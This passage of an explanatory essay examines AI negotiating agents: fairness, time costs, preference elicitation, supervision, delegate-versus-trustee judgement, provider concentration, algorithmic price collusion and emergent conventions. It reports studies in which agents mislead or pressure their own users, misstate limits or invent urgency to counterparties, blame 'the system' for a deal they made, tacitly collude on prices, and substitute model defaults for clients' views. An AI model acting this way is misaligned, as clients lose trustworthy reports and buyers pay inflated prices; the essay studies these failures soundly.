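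That check isn't enough, because people who are used to getting little may ask for little. A buyer whom dealers have overcharged for years might tell her agent to pay up to $95 for the bicycle, while a buyer with better experiences might say $80. An agent that faithfully uses both limits would pass on the old discrimination. Both buyers have the same $100 fallback, so before bargaining, an agent could tell the first buyer what similar bicycles sell for and ask whether she wants to change her limit.

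Price gaps that appear when only a person's name changes are the hardest to defend. The buyer pays more than an otherwise identical customer because of what the seller assumes about people like her. This is true even if the seller doesn't dislike the group and uses names only because it is profitable to predict who will pay more.

Opinions differ more about gaps that come from better agents. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) treats them as a question of justice. It points out that agents could help people get more of whatever they value, and that the philosopher John Rawls thought a just society must regulate how goods of this kind are distributed. The opposing argument is that people already pay for better lawyers and estate agents, and few would ban this. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) suggests that people may simply need to use the "best" agent.

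When price is the only issue, that advice can leave everyone worse off. In the earlier figures, a strong agent wins $24 against a weak one, and equal agents win $20 each. Suppose a strong agent costs $3 more per deal.

| | Seller has a weak agent | Seller has a strong agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer has a weak agent | $20 each | buyer $16, seller $21 |
| Buyer has a strong agent | buyer $21, seller $16 | $17 each |

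Each side does better by upgrading, whatever the other side does, so both upgrade and end up with $17 instead of $20. Those who can't afford the $3 upgrade get $16. This is a good argument for giving both sides of a marketplace the same agent, but it is weaker where strong agents also find extra value. If two strong agents included the lock, the surplus would be $55, and each side would have $24.50 after paying for the upgrade.

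Gaps in fluency look more like ordinary differences in haggling skill, which most people tolerate, but they are harder to excuse because they are so much easier to narrow. Haggling takes years to learn, while a company can improve everyone's instructions at once by having the agent ask about fallbacks and limits before it starts. Answering those questions still takes time, and a client who writes her instructions between two jobs has less of it than the participants in the used-car experiment, who could test theirs as often as they liked.

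## How much effort does being represented take?

A client who instructs her agent between two jobs also spends time answering its questions, checking what it agreed to and correcting its mistakes. A comparison of prices leaves out all this time. If it adds up to an evening, saving $8 on a bicycle isn't worth it.

### Ten minutes or forty-five

Suppose the bicycle buyer haggles better than the earlier comparison assumed and could get the price down to $80 in person, while her agent pays $92. The minutes in this table are assumptions.

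| Work | With the agent | In person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saying what she wants | 5 | 0 |
| Supervising, or haggling | 3 | 40 |
| Checking the agreement | 2 | 5 |
| Repairing mistakes | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 45 |

If she values an hour at *w* dollars and spends *t* minutes, then

net gain = gain in money − *w* × *t*/60 − cost of delay − cost of software

Leaving out delay and software for the moment, the better choice depends on *w*:

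| Value of an hour | With the agent | In person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | $8 − $3.33 = $4.67 | $20 − $15.00 = $5.00 |
| $30 | $8 − $5.00 = $3.00 | $20 − $22.50 = −$2.50 |

She pays $12 more with the agent but saves 35 minutes, so the two options break even if she values her time at $20.57 an hour. That figure depends on how well she haggles. If she could only get the price down to $85, the agent would be the better choice if she valued her time at more than $12 an hour.

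Her wage is a rough guide to *w* at best. The US Department of Transportation values time spent on local personal trips at half the traveler's hourly income. By that rule, a buyer who earns $30 an hour would count an hour of haggling as $15, and haggling would again come out ahead, $8.75 to $5.50. Some people also enjoy haggling, and others would pay to avoid it. Valuing time by the wage also makes an agent look more useful to a rich client than to a poor one who got the same price in the same number of minutes. An evaluator should therefore report minutes and dollars separately and let readers apply their own rate.

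The zero for repairs is the least realistic number in the first table. If one purchase in 20 goes wrong and takes two hours to fix, repairs add an average of six minutes per purchase. At $30 an hour, those six minutes use up the agent's remaining $3. A short trial could easily miss this cost, because most clients would have no repairs to report.

But some of the effort carries over to later deals. If the five minutes of explaining also cover a second purchase of the same kind, the average falls to 7.5 minutes per deal. With the user's time valued at $20 an hour, the agent then nets $5.50 per deal, more than haggling in person. A study that gives each participant only one bargain will therefore overstate the effort agents take for a regular user, at least until the user's wishes change and the agent keeps applying the old ones.

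Delay and software are easier to price. A buyer who spends $3 a day on the bus until she has a bicycle loses $3 if the agent waits overnight for her approval. The computing for a negotiation may cost only a few cents, but a client who pays $20 a month for an assistant and uses it for one purchase has spent more than the $8 she gained.

The fallback of buying from the shop takes effort too. If going to the shop across town takes 20 minutes longer than collecting the seller's bicycle, then at $30 an hour the shop's bicycle costs her $110. Buying the seller's bicycle for $92 therefore saves her $18, before counting the time spent on the bargain. An agent that doesn't know about the trip will turn down prices that would have suited her.

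### Project Swap

An agent learns about something like the trip across town only if someone mentions it. Elicitation, the researchers' term for finding out what a person wants, can take the form of an interview, a ranking or a look at past purchases. Anthropic tested how much a very short interview achieves in a book exchange called Project Swap, which it published in September 2026 as a more controlled sequel to Project Deal.

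Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. Each talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, roughly half the time allowed for the interviews in Project Deal. An agent running on Claude then pitched, haggled and struck deals with the other agents on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to get a summer book they would enjoy.

Participants also ranked ten books according to their interests. The agent ranked the same books, and Anthropic compared the two lists pair by pair. If the participant put a thriller above a biography and the agent did too, that pair counted as a match. On average, 61% of pairs matched, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

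Ten books make 45 pairs. An agent that ranked them at random would match about 22 or 23, and a 61% match is about 27. If there are no ties, the figure converts directly into Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 for reversed lists through 0 for unrelated lists to 1 for identical ones:

τ = share of pairs that match − share that don't = 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22

How much a correlation of 0.22 helps depends on how the agent uses its estimates. If people's liking for the books and the agents' estimates of it follow a joint bell curve, the ordinary correlation is sin(π × 0.22/2), or about 0.34. The book the agent ranks first would then be, on average, about the person's fourth choice out of ten, while a book picked at random would average between fifth and sixth.

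Suppose two people each have an unread book, and their agents swap the books because each agent estimates that its person would prefer the other book. If each estimate is right 61% of the time and the errors are independent, both people gain in 37% of swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. Agents that traded only when they were fairly sure would do better on the swaps they made, but they would make fewer swaps.

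Comparing the interview with chance overstates how much it helps, because an agent that had never spoken to its person could probably beat 50% by putting widely liked books first. The five minutes add only the improvement over such a popularity list. The participant's own ranking is also an imperfect standard, because people can only guess whether they will like a book they haven't read. Asking them at the end of the summer would better test whether the trade served them.

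### Missing information or poor trading

The agents traded well, but Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because they didn't know enough about the people they represented.

An evaluator can separate these two losses by comparing three distributions of the books: the best one according to the participants' own rankings, the best one according to the agents' estimates, and the one that the agents' trades produced. Suppose that people would on average get their second choice in the best distribution, their fourth in the one based on estimates, and something between their fourth and fifth in the actual one. Missing information would then account for a loss of two places, and poor trading for about half a place, which is the most that tougher haggling could recover.

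Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. These re-runs take little extra effort, since the participants have already had their chats and ranked their books. The model an agent ran on affected its negotiating results more than the researchers' instructions did.

*Agentic Interactions* found the reverse, but its participants wrote their own strategies, whereas in Project Swap the researchers varied the instructions. Asking for aggressive bargaining gained little in Project Deal too. The two Anthropic experiments suggest that a client with five minutes to instruct her agent would do better to describe what she wants than to advise it on tactics.

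Books are a hard case for elicitation, though, because taste in books is difficult to put into words. Nearly everyone who buys a bicycle wants to pay less for it, so an agent that haggles only over price can skip most of the interview. The interview takes more work when there are more terms to settle. The simulated car sales of Cosentino and colleagues had ten terms, and if each had three options, there would be 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 possible packages, too many for a client to rank. The agent has to ask her how much each term matters and assume that the value of a package is the sum of the values of its terms. That assumption fails if, for example, she wants the long warranty only on the older car.

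For a short list, asking the client to rank everything may be quicker than an interview. Sorting ten books by comparing two at a time takes about 22 comparisons. At ten seconds each, that is under four minutes, less than the chat took, and it would give the agent her complete ranking. With 100 books, she would need about 525 comparisons and almost an hour and a half. Interviews start to save time somewhere between 10 and 100 books.

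Another question is worth asking only if the expected improvement in the deal is worth more than the time the question takes. Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent considers asking whether she needs a lock. The chance that she does is one in five, the chance that the seller has a spare is one in ten, and the lock would save her $15. The question is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.1 × $15 = $0.30. If it takes her 30 seconds, it costs $0.25 at $30 an hour, slightly less than it is worth. If the seller's advertisement mentions a spare lock, the question is worth $3. An agent can therefore ask fewer and better questions if it looks at what is on offer before it interviews its client.

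### What supervision gains

After the interview, the client can leave the agent alone or stay involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* compared the two in seven bargaining games, including a bicycle sale, a used-car sale, a service contract and the division of $100. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek played the games, and each game had the same model on both sides.

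In the baseline, neither side had a user, and each agent got its client's preferences from its instructions. In the other conditions, one side had a simulated user whom the agent could consult before and during the bargaining. An active user answered properly throughout. A passive user replied to everything with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". A third kind answered properly in the opening conversation and was passive after that.

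| User | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the counterparty | Misconduct towards the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | baseline | 2.6% | impossible |
| Passive | −0.3% | about 4% | 8.6% |
| Active at the start only | +7.0% | about 4% | 8.8% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

Half of the gain came from the opening conversation, so a busy client should probably spend her time there. But the gain doesn't account for the value of a real client's time, because the users were simulated. If 13.7% applied to the bicycle buyer's $8, staying involved would earn her $1.10, which is worth about two minutes of her time at $30 an hour. With $800 at stake on a hospital bill, the same percentage would earn her $110, or more than three and a half hours' worth.

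The gain also varied widely between games. It was 35.8% when the two sides haggled over the price of a single good and 25.9% when they divided the $100. In two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, even though knowing the client's wishes should help both agents find better trades there. An active user therefore seems to help an agent take more from the other side rather than find extra value for both. Only one side had a user in these comparisons. If both clients supervised their agents, much of the advantage might cancel out, but both would still have spent the time.

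Agents with an active user opened more aggressively in some games and made an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 for agents without a user. They also presented a flexible wish as a fixed limit more often, in 17.4% of negotiations compared with 2.9%. In one negotiation, a user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent against inventing a stricter limit, but the agent told the counterparty that the figure was non-negotiable. Presenting wishes as limits was only weakly related to what agents earned.

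The misconduct in the table didn't raise agents' payouts either; the correlation was practically zero. Misconduct towards counterparties consisted mainly of getting the state of the negotiation wrong, along with inventing urgency and offering things that weren't up for negotiation. Longer negotiations gave agents more opportunities for misconduct, but length explained only about a third of the increase.

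An agent without a user has nobody to mislead, so the 14.3% rate of misconduct towards users is not a rise from perfect honesty. The figure also depends heavily on Claude Haiku 4.5, which misled or pressed its user in half of its negotiations. The other seven models averaged about 9%. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest rate, 1.6%, but the model that judged the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from the same family and may have been lenient towards related models.

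Even so, the passive users spent time answering the agent, earned nothing extra by it, and in 8.6% of cases received a false or misleading account. In one such case, the agent said it would make a counteroffer, accepted the counterparty's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

### What checking catches

A client who can't rely on her agent's reports has to check the result herself. The value of a check depends on how often the agent makes a mistake, how much the mistake costs and how often she would spot it:

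value of a check = chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake × chance of spotting it

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a mistake that would cost the bicycle buyer $40, and she would spot half of such mistakes by checking. A two-minute check is then worth $1.00, which is also what her time costs at $30 an hour. If she skims the summary and would spot only one mistake in ten, the check is worth $0.20 but still costs $1.00.

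Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) gives some reason to worry that people will miss an agent's mistakes. In its trial, 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic data analysis problem with an AI agent. At several points, the researchers had secretly given the agent a randomly assigned preference between two reasonable options. The analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. These were experts making the decisions themselves, and a bicycle buyer who glances at a summary between shifts is unlikely to be more independent.

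But both options were defensible, so an analyst who agreed with the agent had not missed a mistake. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that three of the 50 made serious methodological errors, compared with six of 11 analysts who worked without an agent. Analysts took a median of 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. Neither comparison is a fair test of the agent, because the 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average.

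A marketplace could take over part of the checking. Software can compare the agent's report with the original messages, with almost no effort from the client, and alert her only if a price or a term differs. She could then use her two minutes to decide whether she wants the bicycle, which software can't settle for her.

### More bargains, if bargaining is cheap

So far this section has compared two ways of making the same deal. The larger hope is that agents will make deals that nobody now attempts because negotiating them would take more effort than they are worth. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* quotes Anthropic as saying that gains from trade go up if agents reduce friction in a market.

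The argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he argued that if bargaining cost nothing and the law settled who had which rights, people affected by a nuisance would bargain to reach the arrangement with the highest total value. He then stressed that bargaining does have costs, which economists call transaction costs. People have to find each other, state their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it.

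The night deliveries described earlier fit his argument. They save two companies $200 a night and cost 50 neighbours $5 each, or $250 in total. If the companies have the right to deliver, the neighbours could pay them $225 to stay away for a night, and both sides would be $25 better off. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the companies won't pay them $250 to save $200. The lorries stay away in both cases, but the neighbours are $225 richer in the second, so who holds the right matters a great deal to the person an agent represents.

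Before counting the time spent talking, the deal creates $50 for one night. That is $1 per neighbour, or two minutes of their time at $30 an hour. If each neighbour spends five minutes on the deal, their time costs $125 in total and the deal isn't worth making. If agents cut that to 30 seconds each, the time costs $12.50, which leaves $37.50 before the companies' own costs.

Séb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) develops this idea for advanced AI. Agents that know their people's wishes could negotiate over noise, building work and other nuisances that people now leave to general rules or put up with. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) also expect markets of AI agents to offer unprecedented coordination. They also warn of greater inequality and risks to the economic system, and they consider auctions as one way to allocate resources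 fairly among agents.

Easier messaging addresses only part of the problem Coase described. Somebody still has to find out that a night's sleep is worth $5 to one neighbour and nothing to another who works nights. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues counted accurate representation of the user among the main obstacles to negotiating agents, since each question an agent asks burdens the person it is meant to relieve. They wrote before agents could hold a fluent conversation, and a five-minute chat is easier than the forms of 2017. Project Swap suggests that the obstacle is smaller now but remains the main one, since the agents were already better at trading than at identifying what to trade for.

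Wrong estimates matter more when deals take little effort, because agents will make more deals. Suppose the neighbours' agents value a quiet night at $5 each when the true figure is $3. The agents could then pay $225 for something worth $150 to the people they represent. When every deal took an evening of meetings, somebody would probably have noticed the mistake. An assistant with years of its user's messages might not need to ask what her sleep is worth, but messages about noise come mostly from people who complain about it.

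The neighbours also have a motive to mislead. If one of them has her agent say that the lorries don't bother her, she pays nothing and still gets a quiet night if the others pay. Once 11 neighbours do this, the remaining 39 value the night at only $195, and no price suits both them and the companies. Faster agents don't remove the motive, and an agent told to get its client the best deal may start lying by itself. For nuisances that recur every night, this is likely to be a bigger obstacle than time, because a year of 250 deliveries would leave $12,500 to share, enough to justify several evenings of negotiation even without agents.

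Sometimes it is better not to bargain. A shop that charges everyone $100 for a bicycle spares its customers the effort of haggling. If agents make haggling almost effortless, the shop might raise the listed price to $115 and let agents bargain it down to $100. Customers with agents would still pay $100, but they would also spend a few minutes instructing their agents. Customers without agents would have to pay $15 more or haggle themselves.

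### Work for the other side

The buyer's ten minutes also don't include the time the seller spends. An agent doesn't get tired or bored, so it can keep asking for another $2 off long after a human buyer would have given up, and a seller who answers by hand has to read every message. In this table both people value an hour at $30, and the minutes are again assumptions.

| Who bargains | Buyer's minutes | Seller's minutes | $40 surplus minus time |
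| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both in person | 45 | 45 | −$5 |
| Buyer's agent and the seller in person | 10 | 60 | $5 |
| An agent on each side | 10 | 10 | $30 |

At this value of time, the time the pair spend haggling in person is worth more than the sale creates. The buyer's agent saves her 35 minutes but takes up 15 more of the seller's, so the pair save 20 minutes overall even though he is worse off. A survey of agent users would count the full 35. If the agent took up more than 35 extra minutes of the seller's time, the pair would spend more time than before, but the buyer would still be pleased because she would have saved time herself.

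Sellers spend more time answering enquiries when buyers can make them without effort. A buyer who has to write her own messages will contact two or three sellers, while an agent can contact every seller in the city. If 20 agents ask about the same bicycle and each enquiry takes the seller three minutes, he spends an hour, worth $30, on a sale that gains him $32. Nineteen of those conversations end without a deal, so a study that records time only for completed bargains would miss 57 of his 60 minutes.

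Much the same could happen to small suppliers when large companies negotiate with them by software. A supplier that used to receive a standard offer and sign it may now have to defend its prices to an agent that can hold thousands of conversations at once. Each negotiation takes the company almost no effort but takes the supplier's owner an hour. The supplier may still prefer this if the standard offer was bad and the agent has authority to improve it.

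Sellers can respond by getting agents too, which restores the last row of the table for those who can afford an agent and trust it. A marketplace could instead limit each buyer's open enquiries or charge a small refundable deposit for each one. Even a 50-cent deposit would require an agent to estimate whether its client really wanted the bicycle before writing to the seller, so the client would again have to spend five minutes explaining what she wants.

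## How much deciding passes from people to their representatives?

A client who spends five minutes explaining what she wants leaves a lot for her agent to decide, such as which sellers to write to, how low to open and which offers to turn down. If most people's agents run on models from two or three companies, how those companies train their models affects millions of such decisions. And when thousands of agents deal with one another, they may settle on going prices and standard terms that no person or company chose. An evaluator needs different measures for decisions that pass to an agent, to a company and to nobody in particular.

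### Choices the buyer never saw

For a single bargain, a simple measure is the share of consequential choices that the represented person saw or could have changed. A choice is consequential if the other option would have changed her result by more than some amount fixed beforehand, say $5 for a bicycle. The $92 purchase might look like this, with assumed figures for the opening offer:

| The agent's choice | Effect of the other option | She saw it in time | She could have changed it |
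| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening at $85 rather than $65 | $10 | no | no |
| Turning down $84 for collection next week | $8 | no | no |
| Not asking about a lock | $15 | no | yes, in her instructions |
| Paying $92 rather than going to the shop | $8 | yes | yes |

She saw one of the four choices, or 20% by dollar value ($8 of $41). She could have changed two of the four, or 56% by dollar value. The second figure is generous to the agent, because it never occurred to her that the seller might have a spare lock. An evaluator should therefore report both figures.

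Simulations let researchers measure the dollar effects. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) took finished runs back to an earlier point, changed one thing and compared the agent's next move with its original one. In a real sale, the effects can only be estimated.

A low share isn't bad in itself, since nobody uses a representative in order to approve every message. The number of hidden choices she would have made differently matters more. An evaluator could show her 20 of them without revealing what the agent did, and ask what she would have done. If she disagrees with the agent on two of the 20, and 75% of all choices were hidden, then the agent made about 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5% of all choices differently from how she would have, without her knowledge. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, proposes a similar check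 called the Volitional Turing Test, which tests whether a person can tell the agent's decisions from those she would have made herself.

Even the choices a person sees may not be fully her own, because her agent can sway her, as an agent swayed the professional analysts in Anthropic's trial.

### Instructions or judgement

Sometimes an agent departs from its instructions on purpose. In the earlier example, the buyer's agent kept to her $80 limit, so she paid $100 at the shop. If the agent had broken the limit, she would have paid $92 and saved $8.

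Political theorists have long argued about the same choice for human representatives. A delegate does what the people represented have said they want, while a trustee does what he or she judges best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* associates the delegate with James Madison and the trustee with Edmund Burke. In his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke told voters that a representative owed them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

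Burke's reasons apply poorly to a bicycle sale. He complained that binding instructions leave the decision to people who might be 300 miles from those who hear the arguments, but an agent can message its client and often get an answer within minutes. He also said that Parliament was not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests, each an advocate against the others, whereas two agents haggling over a bicycle are advocates of that kind. The tenants' agent has a better claim to be a trustee, because it has to weigh the interests of seven people who are staying against those of three who are leaving, and binding instructions from all ten could leave it unable to accept anything.

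According to Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Burke thought interests were objective and independent of anyone's opinion. That is plausible when the same bicycle costs $92 in one place and $100 in another, but much less so for a novel. Even on price, the agent may be wrong about its client's interest. If she would rather walk than spend more than $80, her real fallback is walking rather than buying the bicycle for $100, so paying $92 leaves her $12 worse off.

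Pitkin's own view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, combines the two models. A representative must act in the interest of the represented, but in a way that they don't object to. The three standards judge the bicycle agent differently:

| Standard | Walks away | Pays $92 without asking | Asks first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegate | correct | a breach, even if it saved her $8 | correct |
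| Trustee | poor, if the shop was her real fallback | good, if the shop was her real fallback | acceptable, but slower |
| Pitkin | poor, if it could have asked | acceptable only if she wouldn't object on hearing why | best |

Asking first passes all three, so a departure without asking is hard to defend unless the offer is about to expire. An evaluator who does apply the trustee standard has to count every departure, good or bad. If an agent breaks its client's limit ten times, gaining $8 in each of eight cases and losing $40 in each of the other two, its judgement has cost her $16, though a company that advertised only the successes could report a gain of $64.

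The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, argues that the old distinction mixes up three things: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement it relies on, and how much it responds to sanctions. A bicycle agent could aim only at its client's good and still rely entirely on its own judgement. Jane Mansbridge, another theorist, suggests choosing representatives who already want what you want, rather than watching them closely. That would suit a busy client, but she would need to know how an agent makes judgements before choosing it.

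### Where a trustee's judgement comes from

An AI agent's judgement comes largely from its training. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model uses that judgement on someone's behalf. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic vote on policy proposals on these people's behalf.

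As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes and a no would serve the person. In one version, it gave each option a score *u* from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods and voted for the option with the higher total:

*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose that over six periods, a yes scores 40 in the first and 70 in each later one, while a no scores 60 in every period. With α = 1, yes wins 390 to 360. With α = 0.5, no wins about 118 to 108. The voter's scores are the same in both cases, so whoever picks α in effect decides the vote.

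The researchers also identified each model's own default position by asking it about every proposal without mentioning a voter. On contested issues such as immigration, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default for 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate, and for 72% when it acted as a trustee that gave most weight to the long term. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 63% to 83%. The shift was largest for people whose views differed most from the models'. Averaged across the models, agreement with the default rose from 19% to almost 62% for Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones.

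In the trustees' favor, their votes usually moved towards the expert view on issues where experts largely agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the voters were invented, so nobody can ask them whether the trustee served them better. Voting also differs from bargaining, though the basic problem seems to carry over. An agent that has to guess whether its client would give up $30 for a longer warranty may fall back on its model's defaults about what people ought to want. An evaluator can check for this by giving the agent the same choice with no client and seeing how often the two answers agree.

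Fulay and colleagues warn that a general shift towards trustees could concentrate a lot of decision-making power in the companies that provide the models. How concentrated that power becomes depends on how many companies there are.

### The same company on both sides

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. If three companies' models act for 60%, 30% and 10% of people, then

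*H* = 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46

This is also the chance that the same company supplies the models on both sides of a randomly paired deal. The American merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated when this figure is above 0.18. The largest company supplies a model on at least one side in 1 − 0.4² = 84% of deals.

The index depends on whether we count assistants or the models they run on. Five shopping assistants with 20% of users each give an index of 0.20, but if three run on one company's model and the other two on models from two other companies, the index for models is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. Buyers and sellers may also prefer different companies. If three companies' shares were 60%, 30% and 10% among buyers but 10%, 30% and 60% among sellers, the chance that a buyer and a seller use the same company's model would be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 +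 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.21.

Having the same model on both sides is risky because any quirk of a popular model affects a large part of the market, though it doesn't mean that either client gets a bad deal. In Liang and Xu's study, for example, Alibaba's Qwen models favoured the buyer when they bargained against copies of themselves. If the company with a 60% share had a model like that, it would be on both sides of 36% of all deals. Those deals would lean towards the buyer, and no seller could tell from his own deal alone.

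A provider may also have a financial stake in what its agents choose. If two shops sell the same bicycle, one for $90 and one for $92, and only the more expensive shop pays the provider a 5% commission, sending the client there costs her $2 and earns the provider $4.60. An evaluator with access to the system could switch the commission to the other shop, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's purchases shift to that shop. An outsider could watch whether purchases change when a shop starts or stops paying commission.

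The harm can occur without a secret arrangement. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents. For instance, if agents tend to buy whatever comes first in a list, a platform might learn to charge sellers more for the top place, while sellers learn to raise their prices once they have it. Shoppers would pay for both increases.

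### High prices without an agreement

Prices can also rise when every agent is loyal to its client. Fish and colleagues showed this with two simulated firms whose agents set prices over 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. With prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm's share of customers was

*e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (1 + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₂)))

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. If each firm chooses its best price given the other's, both charge 1.47 and, with 100 potential customers, each earns about 22. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. But if one firm cut its price from 1.92 to 1.60, its profit would rise to about 41 and its rival's would fall to about 17. The high price therefore lasts only if each firm expects to lose more later from a price cut than it gains now.

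The agents ran on GPT-4. After each round, they saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination, and could not communicate. In 42 runs, prices generally ended up above the competitive level. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Prices were higher when the agents were also told not to undermine profitability than when they were told that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. In the first case, profits were close to a monopolist's.

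In the plans the agents wrote between rounds, 239 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of these scored as closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To see whether this worry affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no, so a merchant who had authorised such an agent in good faith would have had little warning.

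To put different markets on one scale, economists use a collusion index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first wording. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, so Δ = (27.19 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29) = 0.43. The tendency has therefore persisted across several generations of models.

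Lee (2026) found in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that more variety among the models often doesn't help. He placed cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets with four firms and ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. When all four firms used the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT model earned no extra profit, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. An evaluator who looked only at profits would have missed that buyers were paying even more.

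Taken together, the two-model markets and the fully mixed market, which had one firm per model, were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Adding Gemini made mixed markets more collusive than the single-model markets they combined, and adding Claude made them less collusive. Only the fully mixed market, where the company concentration index is 0.25, was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to lead price increases but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek agents, which charged slightly less. The seller whose agent raises the price may therefore not be the one who profits from it.

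These markets are simple. Customers follow a formula, no new sellers can enter, and Lee switched the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting. Buyers' agents might push back harder than the formula does. Lee also cites some evidence from real markets. A 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software (not a language model), but not when only one had.

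Buyers' agents can do the same to sellers. Fish and colleagues found that in repeated auctions between two bidders, agents reminded of the benefits of low bids kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, which would have pleased the people they represented. Agents reminded that high bids win kept an average of 0.6%.

A client's own results may not show that prices have drifted. If the shops' agents raise the price of a bicycle from $100 to $115, the buyer's fallback gets worse, and the surplus from the private sale grows from $40 to $55. With an equal split, she now pays $87.50 instead of $80, but her measured gain rises from $20 to $27.50 and her share of the surplus stays at one half. To catch this, evaluators have to track the fallback itself.

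### A convention among agents

Terms other than prices can also emerge this way. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied how agents settle on a shared name for something. The researchers repeatedly paired two agents at random from a population of 24, all running on the same model, and each of the two picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and the instructions didn't mention a wider population.

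With all four models tested, the whole population came to use a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the models. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The most important result for evaluation comes from a version with only two letters, Q and M. An agent running on Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is no different from chance, so testing each agent on its own first choice would have shown no preference. By an agent's third encounter, the figure had risen to 56.3%, and whole populations went on to favour M. This happened because the model responded unevenly to its memories. After one sequence of two mismatches it chose M 85% of the time, but after the mirror image of that sequence it chose Q only 45% of the time.

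The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of around 25%. In principle, a company whose agents made up 10% of a market could therefore impose a term in some populations but not in others.

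Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg object that the models may simply have recognised a well-known game from their training data and known that players are supposed to converge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked took the game to have only two players. An agent that followed the obvious two-player strategy and stuck to its first successful letter would have made agreement across the population harder. Memorisation also doesn't explain why a determined minority could overturn a convention. The reply is fairly convincing, though it can't rule out that training shaped how the agents reacted to each other. Where a bad standard term came from hardly matters to a client stuck with it, but it matters to an evaluator, who could detect a memorised preference by testing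 one agent but needs a whole population to find one that develops through interaction.

A bigger limitation is that nobody is better off with Q than with M. A seller gains from a 30-day warranty and a buyer from a two-year one, so their agents have a reason to resist each other's convention. The researchers leave such unequal stakes to future work. An experiment on warranties could use the same measure, the difference between the terms single agents choose and the terms populations settle on.

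### Terms without an author

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Andrea Baronchelli (2026), a co-author of the conventions study, draws a political conclusion from both kinds of experiment. The argument starts from Thomas Hobbes's distinction between the actor, who speaks or acts for someone, and the author, who owns the words and actions. An agreement that the actor makes with the author's authority binds the author as though he had made it himself. On this view, the $92 purchase binds the bicycle buyer because she authorised her agent to make it.

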